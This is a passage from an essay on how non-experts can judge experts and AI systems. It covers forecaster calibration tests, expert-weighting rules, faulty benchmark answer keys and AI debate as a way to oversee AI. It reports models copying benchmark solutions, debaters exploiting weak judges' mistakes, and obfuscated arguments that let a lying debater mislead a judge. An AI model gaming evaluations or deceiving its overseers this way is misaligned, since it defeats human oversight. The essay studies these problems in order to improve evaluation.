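2. It can't have rained too seldom on the days when he said 0%, or too often on the days when he said 100%. So somewhere on the scale there are two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained at least as often as he said after the lower one and no more often than he said after the higher one.
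3. He picks one of these two at random, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error.
4. If it rains, that helps the 50% record or hurts the 40% record, depending on which he picked. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, the expected help and harm almost cancel out, whatever the opponent does.

Over a long enough period, the forecaster's predictions will be calibrated to within about the size of the steps, so smaller steps make them better calibrated. He needs only a record of past weather and of his own forecasts.

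Foster and Vohra's survey gives a more general proof. Suppose the opponent had to announce the odds of every possible sequence of weather in advance. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day, report it, and be well calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory applies to contests where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise. It implies that a player who can secure a result after hearing the opponent's odds can also secure it without hearing them. So some randomised method must keep the forecaster well calibrated whatever the weather.

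A stricter test for ignorant forecasters checks calibration on selected days as well as overall. Suppose the weather always alternates between two rainy days and two dry ones. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days taken separately. Checking only the days that come right after two dry ones would expose him, because it always rains on those days. But Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra have shown that an ignorant forecaster can pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out, all at once, if the test goes on long enough.

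Sandroni proved that almost any test has this weakness. He assumed only that the test ends after a fixed number of days, and that it passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least, say, 95% of the time. For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing can find a randomised method that also passes at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes are. The proof uses the same contest. If the opponent announced his odds, the forecaster would know the true probabilities, and the test would have to pass him at least 95% of the time. Keeping the test secret doesn't avoid the problem, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among tests he knows.

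An ignorant source may be just as likely to pass such a test as an informed one, in which case, by Bayes' rule, passing is no evidence of knowledge. But an ignorant forecaster can still be useful. If it rains on 70% of days without any pattern, he will end up giving a chance of rain of about 70%, which is as good as anyone can do.

An ignorant forecaster may also need enormous computing power to pass a test. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised one in which the sequence of wet and dry days can encode a large number followed by its factors. To be sure of passing, the forecaster would have to be able to factor such numbers, whereas the evaluator only has to multiply. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, and evaluators of AI systems are in roughly that position.

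### Comparing rival forecasters

The impossibility results concern a forecaster tested alone, and a rival who knows more can expose him. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on others, and a coin flip each morning decides which. An ignorant forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and no test of his forecasts against the weather can fault him, because the rain looks exactly like a series of fair coin flips. A rival who sees the coin can forecast 80% or 20% correctly each day. On the days when she says 80%, it rains 80% of the time, though he said 50%. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed testing for this by checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast the other gave.

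Another way to compare two forecasters is to multiply the probabilities that each gave to what happened. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use such a comparison to tell an informed expert from an uninformed one. In the coin example, the informed forecaster's product will typically be 20 times the ignorant forecaster's after about 16 days. If she gives the true probabilities, the chance that his product is ever 20 times hers is at most 1 in 20, however he chooses his forecasts. This is because the ratio of his product to hers starts at 1 and, on average, never rises above it.

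A novice can do all of this with a rain gauge and a calculator. So track records are especially informative when two experts contradict each other, which is when the presumption in favour of testimony is useless.

A novice comparing two rival forecasters has to assume that one of them is informed. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if neither knows the truth, both can still produce false forecasts that pass a test meant to identify someone who does. In that case, the novice can learn at most which of them is better at faking knowledge.

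An evaluator with expectations of his own can sometimes test a single forecaster. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives a test that, by the evaluator's own estimate, will probably distinguish an informed expert from an uninformed one. The test rejects informed experts when the evaluator would quickly have learned the true probabilities himself, but this may be tolerable because he needs an expert least in those cases.

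### Weighting the experts

An evaluator can also avoid choosing among experts. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues analysed ways of combining experts' predictions without any assumption about how the events come about. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, applies this branch of machine learning to Goldman's problem. One standard rule works like this:

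1. Give each expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, collect all the forecasts and use their weighted average as your own.
3. When the outcome is known, give each expert a loss between 0 and 1. This can simply be the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so that someone who said 80% loses 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it doesn't.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number that sets how quickly experts lose influence.
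5. Go back to step 2.

For N experts and T rounds, a good choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), which is about 0.136 for 10 experts and 1,000 rounds. If one of the ten loses 0.2 per round and the others each lose 0.5, the best expert's share of the total weight rises from 10% at the start to about 20% after 20 rounds and about 87% after 100.

Whatever happens, the evaluator's total loss will exceed that of the best expert by no more than

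√((T ln N) / 2)

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the evaluator loses at most about 34 more than the best expert. If the best expert loses 200 in total, the evaluator loses at most about 234, even though he knows nothing about the field and didn't know in advance which expert was best. With 100 experts, the maximum difference rises only to about 48.

The reason is that the evaluator does badly only when the experts with the most weight do badly, and then the total weight shrinks quickly. But the total can never be less than the weight of the best expert, which shrinks slowly. Working this out gives

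evaluator's loss − best expert's loss ≤ (ln N) / η + ηT / 8

and the value of η above makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

The guarantee holds even if the experts lie or conspire. The weighting method is also less vulnerable to early luck than Huang's scientists are. An expert who makes five perfect forecasts at the start, while the others lose 0.5 each time, then has only about 40% more weight than each of them. Huang notes that in a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, people learn slowly whom to consult and end up relying on the most reliable members of the group.

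Like the comparative tests, though, the rule guarantees only a relative result. If all ten experts forecast badly, the evaluator will do about as badly as the best of them.

The evaluator also needs many rounds of feedback. With ten experts and only 20 rounds, the same formula allows an extra loss of 4.8, or 0.24 per round, which is almost as large as the difference between the good expert in the example and one who always says 50%. A patient won't have 1,000 operations, and someone who wants a forecast for 2130 can't wait for the result. Herrmann mentions versions of the method for evaluators who learn only some of the outcomes, but their guarantees are weaker.

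The advice may also affect the outcome. Herrmann's favourable example is a coastal city dividing its budget between hurricanes and heatwaves, because the budget doesn't change the weather. The method is harder to use for housing policy, which may itself change house prices. The mechanic's customer has this difficulty too, since once the pads are replaced, nobody will learn whether the old ones would have failed. Herrmann suggests asking experts what would happen under each policy and treating the outcome of the rejected policy as missing, but leaves open whether this would work.

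Finally, the evaluator must be able to bear the losses. The limit of 34 is in units of the worst possible loss in one round. If a bad answer wastes at most an hour, losing 34 extra hours over 1,000 tasks is reasonable for finding a good source, but the guarantee is inadequate if a bad answer can kill someone. The rule also doesn't protect the evaluator from a source that gives 999 good answers to earn his trust and then a disastrous one, because it counts that answer as a single loss.

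### Benchmarks and their answer keys

AI developers compile track records with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an answer key or some other way of marking. A benchmark can produce thousands of results in an afternoon, far more than anyone could collect by checking predictions of rare events such as eclipses. But the people who write an answer key can make mistakes, and a system that answers correctly where the key is wrong loses marks.

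Wrong answer keys are common even in prominent benchmarks. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, some at research level. In a May 2026 update to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

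Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all the systems' scores rose after the corrections, while their rankings stayed broadly similar. The faulty version was therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the systems could do, though it ranked them reasonably well. We would expect this if the errors had lowered every system's score by about the same proportion.

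Errors in an answer key can reverse a ranking if some systems make the same errors. Suppose a key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and two systems each get 86 of the other 90 right. The first system also answers those ten correctly, while the second gives the same wrong answers as the key. The second system then scores 96 and the first scores 86, although the first answered 96 questions correctly and the second only 86.

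Epoch used AI to look for the errors and people to confirm them, which fits Christiano's claim that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Such a review is less certain to find an error that the AI systems shared with the author. If reviewers look mainly at problems where strong systems disagree with the answer key, they will tend to find the errors that lowered scores and miss the ones that raised them.

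Programming benchmarks use tests instead of written answers, but people write the tests too. SWE-bench Verified asks systems to fix problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and recommended against it in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Useful Machines reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since o3 had struggled with these problems, but 82 faulty problems would still be 16% of the benchmark's 500.

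The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If those 82 problems had rejected every correct solution, a system that always wrote correct code would have scored about 84%, so some of the apparent slowdown may have come from flaws in the benchmark. High scores were also suspect, because the problems came from public code that developers use for training, so a system might have been trained on the solutions.

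OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. It adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming a test for its models' failures, but it was withdrawing its own recommendation, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

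### When the system knows more than the author of the key

Errors in an answer key do little harm while the systems being tested make many more mistakes than the key's author. As the systems improve, the key's errors account for a growing share of the marks they lose. If a key is right on 90% of questions, a perfect system scores 90%, and any system that scores higher must be matching some of the key's wrong answers. Above 90%, a higher score may mean that a system gets fewer questions right, or that it has learned what the author was likely to write.

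In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines that people in 1970 had decided to measure chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The method would have worked well for decades and then begun to fail in the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. In practice, people rank chess programs by the results of games between them instead of by grandmasters' opinions.

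Few other fields have results this easy to read. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, needs no answer key because it gives systems open problems to settle in Lean. Results are harder to check in medicine. Manheim considers an AI system that finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. If doctors wrote the answer key, the system would lose a mark. A year later the tumour might be visible to everyone, which would make the diagnosis exoteric, like the eclipse, but only if somebody went back to check. If the system recommended a better treatment that the doctors thought dangerous, they would refuse to give it, so there would be no result to check.

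## Debate before a judge who knows less

Doctors who refuse to try a treatment that an AI system recommends could still ask a second system what is wrong with the recommendation and listen to the two argue. Courts handle scientific disputes in much this way, and some AI researchers hope to supervise advanced systems by making them argue in front of a person. A rival finds the flaw in an answer for the judge, but the judge still has to recognize that it is a flaw.

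### Following an argument and rating the arguers

Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect justification for believing an expert's conclusion. A listener has direct justification if he becomes justified in believing the expert's premises, sees that they strongly support her conclusion, and believes it for that reason. He has indirect justification if he infers from how the experts argue that one knows more than the other, and then that her conclusion is more likely to be true.

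Novices can rarely get direct justification. Suppose two cardiologists disagree about whether a patient needs an operation, and one of them cites a trial. The patient can't tell whether the trial was sound or whether a result in older people applies to him. If the other cardiologist disputes both points, the patient still can't judge them.

The patient may still notice that one cardiologist rebutted everything the other said and was not rebutted in return. He can infer that she probably did better because she knows more, which Goldman treats as an inference to the best explanation. The patient then has a reason to think that she has good reasons for her view, although he has none of those reasons himself. Goldman complains that Hardwig gives this possibility too little attention.

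Levy, citing the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, thinks that familiarity with the issues and skill in argument explain a strong debate performance just as well as expertise does. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He suspects that disputes about climate change persist partly because both sides appear to have good arguments and replies.

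Preparation probably doesn't win every debate, but it can mislead a novice without doing so. Suppose a novice watches a genuine expert debate a hired advocate and doesn't know which is which. If the expert wins 80% of such debates, the novice will be right 80% of the time by siding with the winner. If the advocate has prepared for a month and now wins 60% of them, siding with the winner makes the novice right only 40% of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. He can't tell from a single debate which situation he is in.

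### Scientific witnesses in court

American judges give jurors some help in choosing between scientific witnesses by first deciding which scientific testimony they may hear. From 1923 to 1993 the governing test came from *Frye v. United States*, which required the principle behind the testimony to have "gained general acceptance" in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced this test with four criteria, none of them necessary or sufficient: general acceptance, peer review and publication, whether the method can be tested, and its error rate.

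Under the *Frye* test, a judge only has to find out what other experts think of the science, not assess it himself. But he still has to decide whose opinions count. Astrologers generally accept astrology, so the test works only if the judge can tell that astrologers are the wrong people to ask. Peer review has the same weakness, since astrologers can review one another's papers.

A judge can understand an error rate without understanding the method behind it. If fingerprint examiners compare prints whose true sources the testers already know, anyone can see how often the examiners are wrong. The result is a track record for the method, which is much easier to get than a track record for the witness.

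Goldman points out that deciding whether to admit testimony is separate from deciding how far to trust it. The two are connected, though, because courts exclude weak science on the assumption that whatever jurors hear is likely to influence them.

The legal scholar Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that non-expert judges cannot justifiably choose between competing scientific experts. This is close to the recognition version of the shared-capacity claim. Brewer's claim seems too strong when one side's method has a high error rate or no support outside a small circle. It is much more plausible when both experts use accepted methods and have published their work, because the admissibility tests then let both testify. Jurors are left with the debate itself, and lawyers chose both experts partly for how well they perform in debate.

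### How AI debate is supposed to work

In court, neither expert has spent years learning that false statements lose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to train AI systems in just this way, by having them play a game many times:

1. Two systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which system told him the most true and useful things.
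4. One system's gain is the other's loss, so neither profits from letting a false statement pass.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

They illustrate the game with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 26. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a count that is wrong, and Alice has to split that count in the same way.

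| Range | Alice's total | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 3 in 76–88, 2 in 89–100 | 76–88 |
| 76–88 | 3 | 1 in 76–82, 2 in 83–88 | 83–88 |
| 83–88 | 2 | 1 in 83–85, 1 in 86–88 | 86–88 |
| 86–88 | 1 | 1 in 86–87, 0 at 88 | 86–87 |
| 86–87 | 1 | 0 at 86, 1 at 87 | 87 |

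Alice must now claim that 87 is prime, but the judge can see that it is 3 × 29. He has checked a few additions and one number without ever counting the primes. For a limit of a billion, the debate would take about 30 rounds instead of seven.

Debates outside mathematics could narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a library (a collection of ready-made code). The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company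 runs.

Irving and colleagues support this with a theorem. A judge who can do any calculation that a computer can do quickly can check a single source's answers to questions in NP. With two debaters and enough turns, the same judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. An interactive proof with one source also reaches PSPACE, but methods like the sum-check need an exact formula, and nobody has one for human judgment. The judge in a debate doesn't need a formula, because a rival debater looks for the lie.

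The theorem assumes optimal play, where both debaters always make the best possible statement, however much computing it takes to find. In the example, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong. If he disputes the count for 1–50, which is correct, Alice can defend it at every step and win with a false total.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the possible factors into a lower and an upper range and says neither contains a factor. Bob knows she is lying, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But he can't tell which range to dispute without finding a factor, which is practically impossible. He has to guess, round after round, and will almost certainly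 end up disputing something true.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it came up naturally in experimental work that Beth Barnes described in 2020. The judge can't solve it by letting Bob win whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about every sound argument.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side has the advantage even with limited computing time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that this requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the program, they would have to document how and why every part works, so they would no longer benefit from focusing on one small point.

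Their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, keeps the zooming in but changes Bob's job:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. He doesn't have to say which one is false.
3. Alice picks one claim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn.
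4. This continues until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger. In the early rounds, Bob's next set of probabilities stands in for the truth. The last round uses human judgment and has the largest reward.

Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that her argument is certainly wrong and still give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob was off by only 0.1. If she argues for that claim in the same way, his error shrinks to 0.01. She earns almost nothing, because she can't point to any probability he gave that is badly wrong.

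Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's gains in this way with effort comparable to the prover's. But the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only if the prover splits her argument into rounds of a few claims each.

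An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In symbols, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion fails ≤ ρ × ε

and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those would have to be worthless before the majority disappeared, which makes ρ equal to 4. So if each has a 5% chance of being worthless, the majority has at most a 20% chance of disappearing, even if the flaws tend to occur together. An argument with 100 claims that all have to be true has a ρ of 100, and a 1% doubt about each could sink it.

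The protocol rejects arguments that are too delicate, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated arguments. This is cautious, but it may rule out some of the work that people most want from AI systems. The guaranteed reward is also small. If the largest reward in any round is 1, the average reward for a debate d levels deep is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and five levels, that minimum is 1/4,096, which might be hard to detect among the errors of human judges.

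The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability wrongly. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error. Their correction supports the idea behind debate that a rival may find what an author missed, though these researchers were experts too.

### Judges who haven't read the text

A judge may know less than the debaters because they have seen information he hasn't, or he may have all the information and still be unable to solve the problem. Most of the early experiments tested the first kind of gap, which is easier for a debate to close.

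In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel contained. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if debaters can't falsify what they reveal.

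Later researchers used reading comprehension questions about a long text that the judge hadn't read. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates, of one or two turns, did not make human judges more accurate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Julian Michael and colleagues had better results with human judges in 2023. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker models judge, and that judges did better when the debaters were optimised to be more persuasive.

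Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single source, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human judges made many of their errors under consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, a rival who has read the text can show the judge that evidence.

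Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text himself, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence, not from judging it better. They add that a consultant who has to defend an answer it would never have chosen is a weak baseline.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing a gap in ability by having weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate still beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin. On tasks where the judge could see all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

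### Judges who couldn't solve the problem

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues directly tested debate before a judge less capable than the debaters. A stronger model, the proposer, answered a question. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed, and the two then argued. A weaker model, the judge, could see the question and the answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check.

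The table shows the gain from debate in points of macro-F1. This score, out of 100, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the answer for itself, among reviewed transcripts where it reached the right verdict.

| Debater → judge | Task | Each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself, without critic → with critic |
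|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 74% → 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% → 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% → 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 68% → 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65% → 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

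Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it much better at judging puzzle answers. This is hard to reconcile with the production version of the shared-capacity claim. The critics gave the judges something specific to check, such as an input that would break a program or a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. Where debate helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before.

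Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. The two judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. Both conditions failed in the same two of only five pairings, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the largest Qwen model's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

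After the critic's first statement, further argument made almost no difference. The judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions whether or not they saw the rebuttals. On these tasks, a single criticism worked as well as a debate and used fewer resources. This fits somewhat poorly with the theory, in which the judge learns the truth only at the end of a long exchange, but these problems may not have needed one.

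Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. After reading a debate, human judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. With a single consultant, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

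These judges improved, but they ended up not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, so chance could easily produce a nine-point difference between two groups' final scores, though the debate group had also started lower. Highly confident judges were right more often. Among judges who read debates, including some who then discussed them in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

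Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Both answered most questions correctly before the debate, which left little room for improvement. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Reading both sides seems to have reinforced the belief.

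A judge who can't follow a debate between experts might prefer to see them resolve their disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with adversarial debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. But the two models may agree on a mistake they share, and a judge too weak to follow the dispute is unlikely to notice.

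The original proposal calls for training debaters on the judges' verdicts, which is where Goodhart's law would apply, but none of these experiments did so. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained with debate. In one, debaters became more accurate at mathematics under a weaker judge but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The other found less reward hacking with debate than with a standard method of training on an AI system's feedback. Debate may therefore reduce reward hacking, but it hasn't eliminated it.

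### Accepting whatever survives criticism

If most of the benefit of debate comes from one good criticism, an evaluator could skip the debate over which answer is right and ask only whether anyone can show that an answer is wrong. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, for a time when people can no longer write reliable answer keys. An answer counts as correct if no critic identifies an error that a judge with limited time can confirm, for example by checking a counterexample or a step in the algebra.

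Eight models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 branches of mathematics, 352 in all, and answered one another's questions. To keep out impossible or meaningless questions, a question was dropped if another model's criticism of its author's answer was upheld. A model that criticised an answer had to name the error, and the two sides could then argue about it for up to five turns each. A panel of other models ruled on the criticism. If the panel wasn't unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate decided, and they spent about 90 hours on this work.

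The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores on three ordinary mathematics competitions. It hardly changed when a single model made the rulings instead of humans, even when that model was GPT-3.5, which was by far the worst at answering the questions. So a weak model's rulings on specific errors were enough to rank much stronger models. But the models differed so much in ability that a judge could have made quite a few mistakes without changing their order.

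Marro and colleagues also treated the judgments of a newer model, GPT-5.4, as correct. By that standard, the models' share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while every model's critiques agreed with GPT-5.4 at least 88% of the time. If GPT-5.4 was usually right, catching errors was much easier than avoiding them.

Marro and colleagues stress that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer is correct. A stronger critic may later find a flaw. They looked for missed errors by comparing pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question. About 4% of these pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each was wrong. Among the strongest models, almost none did. This is encouraging, but two answers that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, and a critic that shares the mistake won't object to either. Strong models tend to share more of their errors, so the method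 may overlook the errors that the best systems have in common.

The method also depends on errors that someone can point to. A wrong proof contains a wrong step, but bad advice about a career or a law may contain no single statement that a judge could confirm to be false.

### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted June 2026) gives a reason to worry about any method that relies on a listener's judgment. In the study, AI systems and people tried to change British participants' minds about policy issues in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a conversation about something else did. The AI systems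 moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

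Participants were also bad at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Goldman's novice is supposed to infer knowledge from how people argue, but these participants felt they had learned a lot whether or not the claims were accurate.

Each participant in the study heard only one side, so it doesn't show that AI debate fails. Its setup was closer to consultancy, which helped human judges least in the other experiments. The issues were also political questions without an agreed answer, so nobody could measure whether participants got nearer the truth. If both debaters are equally persuasive, their skill might cancel out, and the one with the truth on its side would still have better material to argue from. Levy's worry applies only if a debater can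 win without that advantage.

A debater that writes at its own pace might gain an advantage by making more claims than its opponent can answer or the judge can check. A limit on length might help. In one study, limits on length and speed together removed the AI's advantage over debaters who had practised against it, though the study didn't test a length limit alone. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn, mainly to keep their human judges' attention. But a strict limit hurts an honest debater whose point takes longer to explain than the lie it answers.

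## Credentials, chains of evaluators and fields with no outside test

A patient who can't judge a surgeon's work, arguments or record can still look at her certificate, which shows that other surgeons, who have the expertise he lacks, judged her competent. But he then needs a reason to trust those examiners.

As Levy points out, relying on other experts' appraisals may only raise the same question about those experts. The patient can ask who accredits the surgeons' examining board, then who oversees the accreditor. The answers may go on forever, or they may be circular, as when the board is considered reliable because leading surgeons say so, and they are considered leading surgeons because the board certified them. Or the answers may end with something the patient can check for himself, which is the only case where he has a reason that doesn't rest on more testimony.

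Nguyen, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that lay people can often follow a chain of evaluators to a test they can check for themselves. Credentials shift the question from individual experts to whole fields, and an outsider can sometimes test a field when he can't test its members. He can't follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so he has reason to trust the profession's standards and therefore its licences. Particle physics offers him no such test, but nuclear engineers depend on it and their reactors work. Nguyen is applying Kitcher's indirect calibration to fields instead of colleagues. Distrust can spread the same way. Nguyen imagines a discipline called "Jungian macroeconomics". If every field that drew on it began to fail its own tests, an outsider could come to doubt the discipline without reading any of its work.

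This resolves the regress for many sciences, but the evidence is weaker for individual experts and for claims further from what was tested. Safe planes show that most licensed engineers are competent, but that doesn't help anyone choose between two who disagree. A working reactor supports the physics that engineers use, but gives much less support to a physicist's views on the origin of the universe.

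### Fluency without practice

Some people who assess experts are neither novices nor experts. A science journalist or the manager of a research fund may follow a field closely for years without doing an experiment. Such people can acquire what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. They acquire it mainly by spending a long time talking with practitioners.

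Collins and Evans used imitation games, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, to test whether people can pass as having an ability they lack. A judge who has the ability puts written questions to two hidden people, one who has it and one who pretends to, and tries to tell them apart. Colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally usually fooled the judge, but people without perfect pitch who pretended to have it did not. Collins and Evans explain the difference by experience, since colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, while hardly anyone grows up among people with perfect pitch.

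Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, took the test himself. In 2006, nine researchers in the field compared his answers to technical questions with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

These results are good evidence of an ability between the novice's and the expert's. Someone who has it may know which objections practitioners take seriously and whose work they rely on, which is often what an evaluator needs to know. But the game shows only that Collins could talk like a physicist, not that he could tell a sound result from an unsound one.

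The result also casts doubt on the idea that experts can recognise one another by talking. The judges had the expertise in question and still couldn't tell a practising physicist from a man who only talked about physics. So even when an expert asks the questions, a language model's fluent answers are weak evidence that it could do the work.

### AI supervised by slightly weaker AI

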